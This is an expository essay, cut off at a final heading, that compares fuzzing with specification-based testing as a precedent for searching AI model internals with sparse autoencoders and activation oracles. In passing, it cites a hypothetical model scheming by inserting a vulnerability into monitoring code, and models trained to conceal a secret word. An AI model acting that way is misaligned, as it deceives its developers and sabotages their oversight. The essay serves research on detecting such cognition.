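# Fuzzing and specification-based testing as a precedent for searching the internals of AI models

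## Two ways to test a program, and the question about AI models

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on a very large number of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for signs of failure, usually a crash. In specification-based testing, testers instead work out inputs and expected results from a statement of what the program should do. Researchers who study the internals of AI models face a comparable choice. They can look for particular dangers that somebody has already described, or they can search a model's internals without such a description. The success of fuzzing seems to give some reason to expect results from the second approach, but the strength of that reason depends on why fuzzing succeeded.

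### One parser, tested twice

A parser is a program that reads a file and interprets its bytes. For example, a parser for a tiny image format could have the following complete specification. A valid file starts with the four characters PIC1, continues with one byte for the width and one for the height, and then holds one byte of brightness (0 to 255) for each pixel. The program prints the average brightness. If the first four characters are wrong, or if the file holds fewer pixel bytes than width times height, it prints "invalid file".

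A tester can derive test inputs and their expected results directly from the specification. A 2 × 2 image with pixels 10, 20, 30 and 40 should give 25. A file that starts with PIC2 should give "invalid file", and so should a 2 × 2 image with only three pixels. The largest image the format allows, 255 × 255, with every pixel set to 7, should give 7. Suppose the program passes all four tests.

The simplest fuzzer would write files of random bytes, but only about one in 4.3 billion (256 to the fourth power) would start with the right four characters, and the program would reject the rest at its first check. A better fuzzer starts from the valid 2 × 2 file, which is ten bytes long. For each try, it makes a fresh copy and overwrites one randomly chosen byte with a random value. About once in 1,280 tries, this sets the width or height to zero. The program then calculates that there should be no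 pixels, finds that the file is long enough, adds up nothing and divides by zero. If the program is written in C with whole-number arithmetic, it crashes on an ordinary PC. The fuzzer keeps the file that caused the crash, and nobody has had to decide what the average brightness of an image with no pixels should be to find it.

The specification is silent about such images, which is why none of the four cases tried one. (An experienced tester might well have thought of zero. The fuzzer did not depend on anyone's thinking of it.)

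Test cases can also catch a bug that the fuzzer misses. Suppose the programmer had divided by width plus height instead of width times height. The first case misses this bug because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4, but the 255 × 255 image gives 892 when the correct average under the specification is 7. The fuzzer can run this version all night and produce millions of wrong averages without reporting anything, because the program never crashes.

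The two testers differ in how they tell a good result from a bad one at least as much as in where their inputs come from. Software researchers call any procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour is acceptable a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function *D* that takes a sequence of things done to a system and things observed in response, and returns true or false. The function may be partial, giving no answer for some sequences. The paper compares *D* with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is really correct, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything that is really correct, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The tester's four cases make up a partial oracle, which is right about four files and gives no answer for the rest. The rule "a crash is a fault" gives an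 answer for every file. It is complete, as long as every crash really is a fault, but very far from sound, as the wrong averages show.

Barr and colleagues point out that where no automatic oracle exists, a human has to judge each output. Fuzzing avoided that work. The term "fuzz" goes back to Barton Miller, who assigned the original project in a graduate operating systems course in 1988 and published the first results with two co-authors in 1990. Under the rule described in UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and otherwise passes, even if its response isn't sensible or it quietly exits. Because the rule doesn't depend on what a program is for, Miller's group could automate most of the work and compare results across applications, operating systems and vendors.

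Later definitions are broader. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs it expects. They call the fuzzer's oracle a "bug oracle", a program that decides whether an execution has violated a given security policy. Early fuzzers used the simplest policy, that the program must not crash, but any policy that can be checked by watching the program run would work. According to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), fuzzing still relies largely on crashes as its sole oracle, although the short programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test can include explicit checks.

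A fuzzer can also use the program's specification. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes fuzzers that never look at a program's code and build their inputs from visible specifications such as file formats, but still judge the result by crashes or abnormal signals. Such a fuzzer would put PIC1 first in its inputs but would not check whether the answer is 25.

### What there is to search in a neural network

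A language model is a neural network, a long series of layers of arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can record all the activations, which is more than most fuzzers see of a program, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put their count in the billions and call them notoriously hard to interpret. Examining single units is of limited help, since most of them respond to several quite different kinds of text.

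Many researchers therefore suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, a particular combination of many units. A direction that appears to stand for one concept is called a feature, and a common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to reproduce the activations it receives while using only a few of its many internal units at a time. If *x* is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as a sum

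$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n,$$

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with an autoencoder of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, and in all their autoencoders fewer than 60 features were active at once. When they ran 10 million tokens of sample text through the model in short passages, about 15% of the 131,000 never became active at all. With longer passages the silent share fell to 5%. A feature, like the parser's division by zero, shows itself only when the right input comes along.

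The autoencoder suits a search without hypotheses because nobody has to give it a list of concepts to find. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that the method removes the need for labelled training examples but moves the labour to interpretation, because someone still has to look at the texts that activate each feature and work out what they have in common. Another language model can do this work. Paulo and colleagues showed a model 40 short examples per feature and asked for a description, and they put the cost at $200 for a million features.

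Researchers can also change an activation and see what happens. Usually they strengthen a direction *d* by replacing the activation *x* with *x* + *c d* for some number *c*, then let the model continue. In the best-known example, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far enough makes a model mention the bridge in its answers to many unrelated questions. These interventions check a feature's label. They also reveal features that studying inputs would not explain. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes a model towards words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Changing an activation is the nearest equivalent to a fuzzer overwriting a byte, except that the change happens in the middle of the computation.

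Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, disagree about whether to begin such work with a hypothesis. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) is an early statement of the strict view that they should. It argues that too many studies never specified what result would count against their idea, and that attractive visualisations tempted people to trust unverified intuitions. *Position* (2025) makes the opposite case, urging researchers to use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns. Someone who asks whether a text mentions dogs already has the concept, and on tasks like that autoencoders have done worse than the methods researchers compared them with. The paper maintains that autoencoders are strong when the concept is the answer, as when someone asks which concepts are biasing a model's outputs. The two sides partly agree. The 2020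 paper allows that an interpretability method may merely suggest an idea for other methods to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses undirected discovery to produce hypotheses and then tries to falsify them, and *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) likewise offers the features it discovers as hypotheses for targeted follow-up. The remaining dispute seems to be about how much the search is worth before anyone has done the follow-up.

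### The argument from precedent

Fuzzing bears on that dispute through an argument that people seldom write out in full. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

1. Fuzzing has found faults that tests derived from specifications missed.
2. It could do so because it did not start from anyone's description of what might go wrong. Such descriptions leave out whatever their writers failed to think of.
3. People in the same position write the lists of dangers that researchers look for in AI models, so those lists leave things out too.
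4. Researchers should therefore also search the internals of models without a list, and can expect to find dangers that nobody has described.

The first step is well supported. Manès and colleagues list Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that use fuzzing in their secure development practice. The third step is hard to deny as a general point about lists, and models do produce surprises. Google DeepMind's team found unusual displays of emotion when it searched Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts for anything weird.

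The second step is mistaken because the search alone does not explain the success. If the programmer in the example of the image with no pixels had used floating-point numbers, the kind computers use for fractions, dividing zero by zero would not have crashed the program. It would have produced a special value called "not a number", and the parser would have printed "nan" and exited normally. The fuzzer would still generate exactly the same file, at the same rate of one in 1,280, and the search would be just as free of preconceptions. But it would find nothing, because the file counted as a finding only when it caused a crash.

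A neural network behaves like the floating-point parser, because its layers will multiply and add almost any numbers a researcher puts in. If the researcher turns up a feature, the network still produces text. The effect is easy to recognize when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but when it is one slightly odd paragraph among a million, a person or a language model has to decide whether it matters. If they decide by consulting a list of known dangers, the search again depends on the list that step 4 removed. A search can therefore generate candidates without a list and still need one to judge them. Fuzzing needed no list at either stage, because the operating system detected the crash. The argument holds only if something in a neural network can do the same job, or if a weaker substitute is good enough.

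The working definition of dangerous cognition, the target of the search, is internal processing that leads a model towards harm or hides such an aim, whether or not it shows in the output. In an example from Google DeepMind's team, a model introduces a security vulnerability into critical monitoring code, and the developers want to know whether it was scheming or just confused. The code may be identical in the two cases, but the team wants very different responses to them. Both cases fit the definition because the processing leads to harm, though only the scheming model is hiding anything. For the comparison with fuzzing, the most important part of the definition is that the processing need not show in the output, since a model that means harm but has so far behaved well has produced no bad output for anyone to catch. The definition also doesn't provide a test, because a person has to judge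 what counts as harm, whereas any operating system can recognise a crash.

### Two words with other meanings

Interpretability researchers already use two of the terms above for something else.

"Fuzzing" is also the name of a method that Paulo and colleagues introduced for grading descriptions of features. A language model receives a feature's description, say "verbs and prepositions that indicate a return", and sentences in which certain tokens are marked, and has to identify the sentences that are marked correctly. If it does well, the description is a good guide to where the feature is active. A description that captures the right words but not the right contexts can still score high, so the same researchers pair the method with a second test on whole passages. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is among the other works that use the name this way.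 This kind of fuzzing does not search for faults, but some safety researchers also use the word for adding random noise to a model's activations or weights in the hope of revealing hidden behaviour, which is close to the software meaning.

An "activation oracle" is an activation explainer, a model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations, which is different from a test oracle. Karvonen and colleagues, who chose the name, illustrate it with a model trained to make users guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. They copied activations from that model into a second one and asked the second what was going on, and it described the game and named the word. Cywiński and colleagues had built a set of twenty such models for earlier work. On these, the explainer named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which is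 a large improvement, though it still usually failed. Its answers are also hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes, an explainer may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Even a perfect explainer would only describe activations, and it would become part of a test oracle once somebody added a rule for which descriptions count as a failure.

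## How coverage-guided fuzzing searches a program

### Random characters

Barton Miller's group got the idea for the first fuzzing study when one member was working from home over a dial-up line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line. Surprisingly, these crashed ordinary Unix programs, which at worst should have exited with an error message.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reproduced the effect on purpose. They wrote a program named fuzz that produces a stream of random characters, and another, ptyjig, that feeds the stream to programs that read from a keyboard, such as text editors. Scripts then ran the utilities (the small programs that come with an operating system) on streams of up to 100,000 characters, with and without unprintable characters. After each run, the script checked for a core file, the copy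 of a program's memory that Unix saves when it crashes. When a program seemed to have hung, the team usually waited another five minutes.

They tested 88 utilities across six versions of Unix, and only csh, a program that reads and runs typed commands, on a seventh. The share that crashed or hung ranged from 24.5% (12 of 49) on IBM's AIX to 33.3% (25 of 75) on a Hewlett-Packard system. The editors vi and emacs were among the programs that failed.

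The authors traced most of the failures to specific coding mistakes. Array errors were among the most common. The utility cb, which tidies the layout of C programs, copied characters into an array until it reached a certain closing character, without checking whether the array was full. The debugger adb hung because one of its loops ran until it reached the end of a line, without checking for the end of the file. The unit converter, units, caught arithmetic errors, but its error handler only added one to a count and returned to the faulty instruction, so the same error repeated forever.

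The oddest failure came from csh, which crashed on one system when it received the characters !o%8f. In csh, an exclamation mark repeats the last command that began with the text after it. No earlier command began with o%8f, so csh built the error message "o%8f: Event not found." and passed it to a standard printing routine. That routine treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction, and %8f tells it to print a number, but csh hadn't supplied one. To find this bug by testing the command history, someone would have had to look for a nonexistent command whose name contained a formatting code.

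*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) reran the first study's random streams along with new ones. Failure rates had fallen from 29% to 23% on SunOS, from 33% to 18% on Hewlett-Packard's system and from 24% to 20% on AIX, but many of the bugs reported in the first study were still there. The free GNU utilities had the lowest failure rate, at 6%. None of the network services crashed. More than a quarter of the graphical applications failed even when they received only legal mouse and keyboard events in random order. UW-Madison also lists later studies of Windows NT (2000), Mac OS X (2006) and, again, command-line programs (2020).

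### Keeping the inputs that do something new

Miller's fuzzer did not use the results of one run to choose the input for the next. This is a serious weakness with programs like the image parser, which reject nearly every random file at the first check. Researchers call such fuzzers blackbox because they ignore the program's internal structure. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the code to work out which inputs would reach which parts of it, but this is slow. Greybox fuzzing is a compromise that runs the program at close to full speed and records which parts each input reaches.

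The best-known greybox fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michal Zalewski wrote and named after a breed of rabbit. Its successor is AFL++. The main loop, as *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) and AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* set it out, goes like this:

1. Put one or more sample files, known as the seed corpus, into a queue.
2. Take a seed from the queue and decide how many variants of it to make.
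3. Make a variant by flipping bits, adding small numbers, writing in extreme values, or deleting, copying and splicing pieces.
4. Run the program on the variant and record the edges it takes.
5. If the program crashes or exceeds a time limit, save the variant in a separate folder for a person to examine.
6. If the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, add the variant to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise throw it away.
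7. Once the seed has had its share of variants, go back to step 2.

An edge is a jump between two blocks of a program, where a block is a run of instructions with no branch inside it. If an input *x* takes the program through the blocks *b*₀, *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, the set of edges it covers is

$$E(x) = \{(b_0,b_1),\ (b_1,b_2),\ \dots,\ (b_{n-1},b_n)\}.$$

The fuzzer maintains a set *S* of all edges seen so far. It keeps *x* if *E*(*x*) contains an edge outside *S*, then adds the new edges to *S*. Edge coverage is the size of *S*, often given as a share of all edges in the program.

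Tracking the edges between blocks distinguishes more paths than tracking the blocks alone. The paths A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E visit the same five blocks but differ in three of their four edges. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of the original AFL, security faults come more often from unexpected transitions than from merely reaching a new block. AFL also sorts the number of times a run takes each edge into eight ranges, so going round a loop twice instead of once counts as new, but going round it 48 times instead of 47 does not.

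Recording all this takes little computation. AFL's compiler gives each block a random number and inserts about three lines of code at each branch. That code combines the numbers of the current and previous blocks into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the counter there. The record is approximate because different edges sometimes share a counter. This happens to about 1.5% of edges in a program with 2,000 branches and about 30% in one with 50,000.

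The same document compares this kind of guidance with weaker kinds by fuzzing GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes (a "diff") to a file. Each session started from a dummy text file.

| Guidance | Edges reached | File that covered the most |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting file alone) | 163 | – |
| Blind mutation, for a similar number of cycles | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 1,130 | Almost valid diff |
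| New edges | 2,070 | Diff with one change |
| New edges and counts (AFL) | 2,597 | Diff with four changes |

These figures come from one program and measure how much of it the fuzzer reached, not how many faults it found. In a related experiment that started from a valid diff and left out the random changes, AFL's full method found one crash and the other methods found none, which is too few to conclude much from. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence from a wider range of C programs, in which Böhme and others found a strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer achieves and the number of bugs it finds.

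Coverage guides the search but doesn't detect faults. An input that reaches a new edge is a good starting point for more inputs whether or not the program handled it correctly, and the fuzzer reports a fault only when the program crashes or exceeds the time limit (step 5). In the parser example, coverage would help a fuzzer reach the code that divides by the number of pixels, but not notice that the average was wrong.

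The loop also has no built-in end. AFL++'s documentation recommends running it until at least one full pass through the queue produces no new finds, which can take from a couple of hours to a week.

### Guessing four bytes

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* presents the work of Böhme's group on AFL using a small C program that crashes only if its input is "bad!". The program makes it easy to calculate how much the coverage feedback helps.

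```
void crashme(char *s) {
  if (s[0] == 'b')          // check A
    if (s[1] == 'a')        // check B
      if (s[2] == 'd')      // check C
        if (s[3] == '!')    // check D
          abort();          // crash
}
```

A fuzzer that writes four random bytes each time needs about 2³² tries on average, the same 4.3 billion as for the characters PIC1.

A simple greybox fuzzer might start from the seed "good" and change one randomly chosen byte to a random value on each try. The seed fails check A, so the only edge seen so far leads from A to the exit. To make progress, the fuzzer has to pick the first of the four positions (one chance in 4) and write a "b" there (one chance in 256), which takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average. The resulting file, "bood", passes check A and covers two new edges, so the fuzzer keeps it and no longer has to find the first byte.

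| File kept | New edges | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| bood | A→B, B→exit | 1,024 |
| baod | B→C, C→exit | 1,024 |
| badd | C→D, D→exit | 1,024 |
| bad! | D→crash | 1,024 |

The total is 4,096 tries, or 2¹², which matches the figure on Böhme's slides. At 500 runs per second, roughly the minimum healthy speed according to AFL++'s documentation, that takes about 8 seconds, while 2³² tries would take about 99 days. Without the queue, the same mutations would never succeed, because each try changes only one position and "good" and "bad!" differ in all four.

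The count of 4,096 assumes that the fuzzer always works on the newest seed. If it chose seeds at random from its queue, it would waste half its tries in the second round, two thirds in the third and three quarters in the fourth, and the average total would be 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240. Real fuzzers therefore give some seeds more tries than others in step 2. AFL makes more variants of seeds that are small and run quickly. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observed that most of the inputs AFL generates follow the same few paths. They explored significantly more paths with the same number of tests by favouring seeds whose paths other inputs rarely take.

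The feedback helps only if the program checks its input in small steps. If the programmer had compared all four bytes at once, as a single 32-bit number, a partly correct guess would reach no new edge, and the fuzzer would again have one chance in 2³² on each try. In an example from *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018), AFL had to find the value 42 for one such number to reach one of the five paths in a tiny function. After 12 hours and about 311 million inputs, it had found only the other four. The paper's own method found all five in 0.27 seconds with 372 inputs.

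A simpler remedy is to give AFL a dictionary of byte sequences that the file format uses, which brings back a little of the specification. Another is to use a tool that rewrites the program before the test so that it compares one byte at a time. According to *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by fuzzing, this makes such checks much easier to pass.

The image parser could fall on either side of this line, depending on how its programmer wrote the check for PIC1. If the parser compares the characters one by one, a greybox fuzzer can discover them without starting from a valid file. Zalewski demonstrated this on a real format in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a program that expects a JPEG image and a text file containing only "hello". The program rejected the file because of its first two bytes, but AFL eventually produced valid JPEG files, as Gutmann (2016) confirms.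 AFL had no description of the JPEG format, but the edge record let it recover the format piece by piece from the program's own checks.

### The record of OSS-Fuzz

The largest body of evidence on what coverage-guided fuzzing finds comes from OSS-Fuzz, a service Google launched in December 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that it had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. Of these, 264 were potential security vulnerabilities, including 33 in LibreOffice. The service was then processing 10 trillion test inputs a day.

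Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page has kept a running total since. In February 2023 it stood at over 8,900 vulnerabilities and 28,000 bugs that the service had helped find and fix, across 850 projects. Google reported over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs by August 2023, and over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026) said only that the service had reported "tens of thousands of bugs" in *From Finding to Fixing*.

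Google has published little about what kinds of bugs make up these totals. According to Threatpost's *Google’s OSS-Fuzz Finds 1,000 Open Source Bugs*, about half of the bugs found in the first five months were memory leaks or undefined behaviour (operations for which the C and C++ standards prescribe no result). Much of the rest were reads or writes beyond the end of a memory buffer, unexplained crashes, and programs running out of memory.

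Shirai and colleagues provide a more recent and much larger breakdown, covering 61,444 resolved reports from 559 projects up to June 2025. OSS-Fuzz had labelled 23.5% of them as vulnerabilities. The faults differ by programming language. In C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, 48.6% and 50.7% of faults respectively involve the handling of resources, a category that includes buffer overflows, timeouts and running out of memory. In Python, which manages memory automatically, 79% are control-flow faults such as failed assertions, which are checks that programmers wrote into the code. Java and Rust fall in between, at about half. The totals mostly reflect C++, which accounts for 77% of the reports.

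Nearly every bug on these lists can be detected because it stops the program or exhausts its time or memory. OSS-Fuzz also compiles the projects with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program when they detect a memory error that would otherwise be silent. Few of the published examples are wrong answers, though Chang and colleagues mention one, an arithmetic error in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL.

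People still decide much of what a fuzzer tests. OSS-Fuzz can only test a project for which somebody has written a fuzz target, a short program that passes the generated bytes to a chosen function. In 2023 Google began using language models to write more fuzz targets. According to The Hacker News (2024), these covered over 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and led to the discovery of a fault in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

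### Why tests from a specification had not found these faults

Most of the faults above need an input that, like the image with no pixels, the specification never mentions. A description of cb would explain how the program lays out C code, so a tester working from it would write some C code and check the layout. The fault appears only when more characters arrive than the array can hold. In the 1995 version the array had 200 places, a number that was in the source code but that there was no reason to include in the manual.

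Even a tester who tried 300 characters might see nothing wrong. The extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, but if the program doesn't use that data again soon, the layout comes out correctly and the test passes. Miller and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program that read from an invalid address crashed immediately on one type of computer but kept running on another.

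Miller and colleagues concede that experienced programmers already know about most of the mistakes the study found, yet the mistakes survived. In the 1995 study, they attribute the array errors to programmers' implicit assumptions about the data they were processing. It seems likely that the people who wrote the manuals and tests often shared those assumptions, because a manual describes what sensible users do.

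There is good but indirect evidence that ordinary testing had missed these faults. In 1989 it came from AIX, which had gone through commercial product testing but was as prone to these errors as the other systems. The researchers inferred that their method finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find, but they were comparing failure rates and had no list of what IBM had tested.

The OSS-Fuzz totals need similar caution. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, about 77% of which came from recent code changes, and Chang and colleagues say the service often catches such bugs within hours. Those bugs had got past whatever checks the developers ran before adding the changes, but later testing might have found some of them if the fuzzer had not found them first. The fault that sat in OpenSSL for about twenty years is stronger evidence, because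 the developers' tests missed it for all that time.

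## Fuzzing and specification-based testing compared

A single case like the OpenSSL fault doesn't show how often fuzzers find what careful testers missed. Researchers studied this question mathematically long before coverage-guided fuzzers existed, by comparing purely random tests with tests chosen according to a plan.

### Random tests against planned ones

In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from everything the program could receive. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should handle in the same way, then takes some tests from each. Specification-based testing usually uses partition testing. The four files for the image parser came from four such groups: ordinary valid images, files with the wrong first characters, files with too few pixels, and images of the largest size.

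Textbook writers disagreed about which method was better. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, recall that a book from 1979 called random testing probably the poorest method of all, while one from 1978 recommended it for a program's final test. Two formulas are enough to compare them. Let the failure rate θ be the share of possible inputs on which the program fails. One random test misses with probability 1 − θ, so *n* independent tests find at least one failure with probability

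$$P_{\text{random}} = 1 - (1-\theta)^n.$$

If the tester divides the inputs into *k* parts with failure rates θ₁ to θₖ, and runs *n*ᵢ tests in part *i*, the probability is

$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1 - (1-\theta_1)^{n_1}(1-\theta_2)^{n_2}\cdots(1-\theta_k)^{n_k}.$$

Suppose a program fails on one input in 1,000, and each tester runs 1,000 tests. Random testing finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The partition tester divides the inputs into ten parts and runs 100 tests in each, and the chance of finding a failure depends on where the failures are. In the table, all the failures are in one part. The last column gives the result if the partition tester instead allots tests to each part in proportion to its size.

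| Size of the part that holds the failures | Failure rate inside it | Chance with 100 tests per part | Chance with proportional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.65 |

If the failures lie in a part that holds 90% of the inputs, the random tester sends about 900 of the 1,000 tests there and expects one failure, while the partition tester sends only 100 and expects 0.11. If the failures lie in a part that holds 1% of the inputs, the random tester sends about ten tests there and still expects one failure, while the partition tester sends 100 and expects ten. The ratio of the partition tester's expected failures to the random tester's is the failing part's share of the partition tester's tests divided by its share of the inputs.

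Chen and colleagues also set out the conditions under which partition testing always does at least as well as random testing. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, had proved that it does if all the parts are the same size and get the same number of tests. Later work extended the result to parts of any size, as long as each part gets tests in proportion to its size. Under the assumptions of the model, this proportional allotment is the only kind of partition testing that is guaranteed to match or beat random testing wherever the failures are. But as the table shows, it gives up nearly all of the gain from partition testing when the failures lie in a small part.

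### When a tester's beliefs help

Earlier, in 1984, Duran and Ntafos had simulated programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 parts, with one partition test per part. In each part, there was a 2% chance that the program failed on nearly every input; otherwise it failed on fewer than 5%. Partition testing was only slightly better than random testing, which was surprising because it should do well when a program fails either nearly always or very seldom within each part. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be better if working out the parts took more effort than running seven extra tests.

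Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this hard to believe and repeated the simulations with other settings. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in all of these repeats, and making the parts more uniform made little difference. The gap widened only when they made the parts with high failure rates less likely to receive a random input. In the most lopsided case, random testing was 77% as effective. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by putting more tests where failures can occur.

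Every program has a finite number of faults, so some division of its inputs would expose them all, but a tester can't find that division without already knowing the faults. Hamlet and Taylor compare people who prove afterwards that such a division existed to an archer who shoots first and paints the target where the arrow lands.

The parser's division by zero shows how a good belief about faults can help a tester. If width and height are random bytes, about one image in 128 has a zero in at least one of them, so a random tester needs about 128 tests on average to find the fault. A tester who suspects zeros finds it with a single test set aside for them. If that tester had used most of the budget on zeros and the fault had been somewhere else, the belief would have made the search worse, as in the top row of the table.

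Weaker beliefs can help too. Most of these comparisons treat failure rates as fixed, but Gutjahr (1999) treated them as uncertain and found that partition testing then compares more favourably. Suppose a program has two features, one handling 90% of inputs and the other 10%, and each independently has a 50% chance of being completely broken. Testing each feature once finds a failure whenever at least one is broken, which is 75% of the time. Two random tests usually both land on the larger feature, and they find a failure only 54.5% of the time. The tester only needs to believe that a rarely used feature is as likely to be broken as a popular one, without knowing which one is broken.

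### Number of tests against choice of tests

So far both testers have run the same number of tests, but a fuzzer runs vastly more than a person can write. At 500 runs per second it makes about 43 million in a day. If one input in ten million fails, the random-testing formula gives a 99% chance of hitting a failure that day. A tester with 1,000 hand-picked inputs would need to pick them from a region where about one input in 230 fails to do as well. (This is only a rough guide, because a coverage-guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones and does not draw them independently.)

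Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, put a limit on what good choices are worth. They imagined a systematic tester who divides the inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none does, and who tests each group exactly once. No real tester could do this. The random tester picks inputs blindly and often hits the same group again. Both want to reach the point where a share *x* of all inputs lies in groups they have tested. The systematic tester still takes longer on average if each of its tests costs more than

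$$\frac{1}{e\,x\,(1-x)}$$

times as much as a random test, where *e* is about 2.718. For *x* = 0.9 the factor is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41. In their experiments the limit was often stricter, although it can be much looser for a program with a few huge groups and a great many tiny ones.

This arithmetic depends on judging each result quickly. If a person needed a minute to check each output, it would hardly matter that the fuzzer generated the input in two milliseconds. The failure rate also depends on what the tester can recognise as a failure. For the parser that divides by width plus height, θ is close to 1 if the tester knows the right averages and close to 0 if the tester watches only for crashes.

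### Property-based testing

Property-based testing combines generated inputs with some knowledge of what the program should do. The best-known tool is QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property, meaning a rule that should hold for every input, and a generator that produces random inputs of the right kind. QuickCheck tries 100 inputs by default. When one of them breaks the rule, it usually looks for a smaller input that also breaks it, because small examples are easier to understand.

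A property for the image parser might be that the average brightness is never below the darkest pixel or above the brightest. The tester doesn't have to work out the correct average for any image. If the program divides by width plus height instead of width times height, a 10 × 10 image of random pixels gives an average of about 640, and no pixel can be brighter than 255. A 3 × 5 image gives about 240, which might not exceed its brightest pixel, but among 100 images of different sizes some will almost certainly break the rule.

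The property is still much weaker than the specification, because a program that always printed the brightest pixel would satisfy it. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the property is complete, since it accepts every correct answer, but not sound, since it also accepts some wrong ones. The results also depend on the generator. If the tester writes one that picks widths from 1 to 100, it will never produce an image with no pixels, and the division by zero will again stay hidden.

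Some languages let programmers attach such rules to the code as contracts, which state what a routine requires and what it guarantees. The encyclopedia article *Random testing* describes contracts as natural oracles for random inputs. It reports that random testing of this kind finds more bugs than manual inspection or user reports, and that the bugs it finds are different. Fuzzers can similarly use checks that programmers write to stop the program when a condition fails, such as the assertions whose failures OSS-Fuzz reports in Python projects.

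### What years of fuzzing missed

GStreamer, the GNOME desktop's multimedia framework, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the project had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

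GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* also describes fuzzing, but with better starting files. MP4 video files consist of boxes inside boxes, each labelled with its own length. When an ordinary fuzzer inserts or deletes a few bytes in a box, the labelled lengths of that box and every box around it become wrong. The researcher therefore wrote a program that builds a random tree of boxes, gives each a valid type code, fills it with dummy data and calculates the lengths last. It produced about four million small files for the fuzzer to start from, and fuzzing with them found some of the most interesting vulnerabilities.

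Nearly all of the 29 vulnerabilities are memory errors that a fuzzer recognises easily, but the fuzzers had not produced the inputs that would have exposed them. A description of the file format supplied those inputs. As the theory predicts, knowledge about the inputs helped by moving the tests to a region where failures were common. The researcher examined only two of GStreamer's groups of plugins, so the count understates how many vulnerabilities there were.

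In two other projects, the people who set up the fuzzing left gaps. The PDF library Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage, but the OSS-Fuzz build left out some of the libraries used by the document viewers built around it. One of them, DjVuLibre, had a critical vulnerability. Exiv2, which reads and writes the information stored with photographs, had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when outsiders reported further faults. GitHub attributes this to researchers concentrating on code that reads files, because it is the most obvious target for attackers, and neglecting code that writes them. People's ideas about where the dangers are therefore affect what gets fuzzed, even though fuzzing itself doesn't require a list of dangers.

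### Reaching a line without triggering its fault
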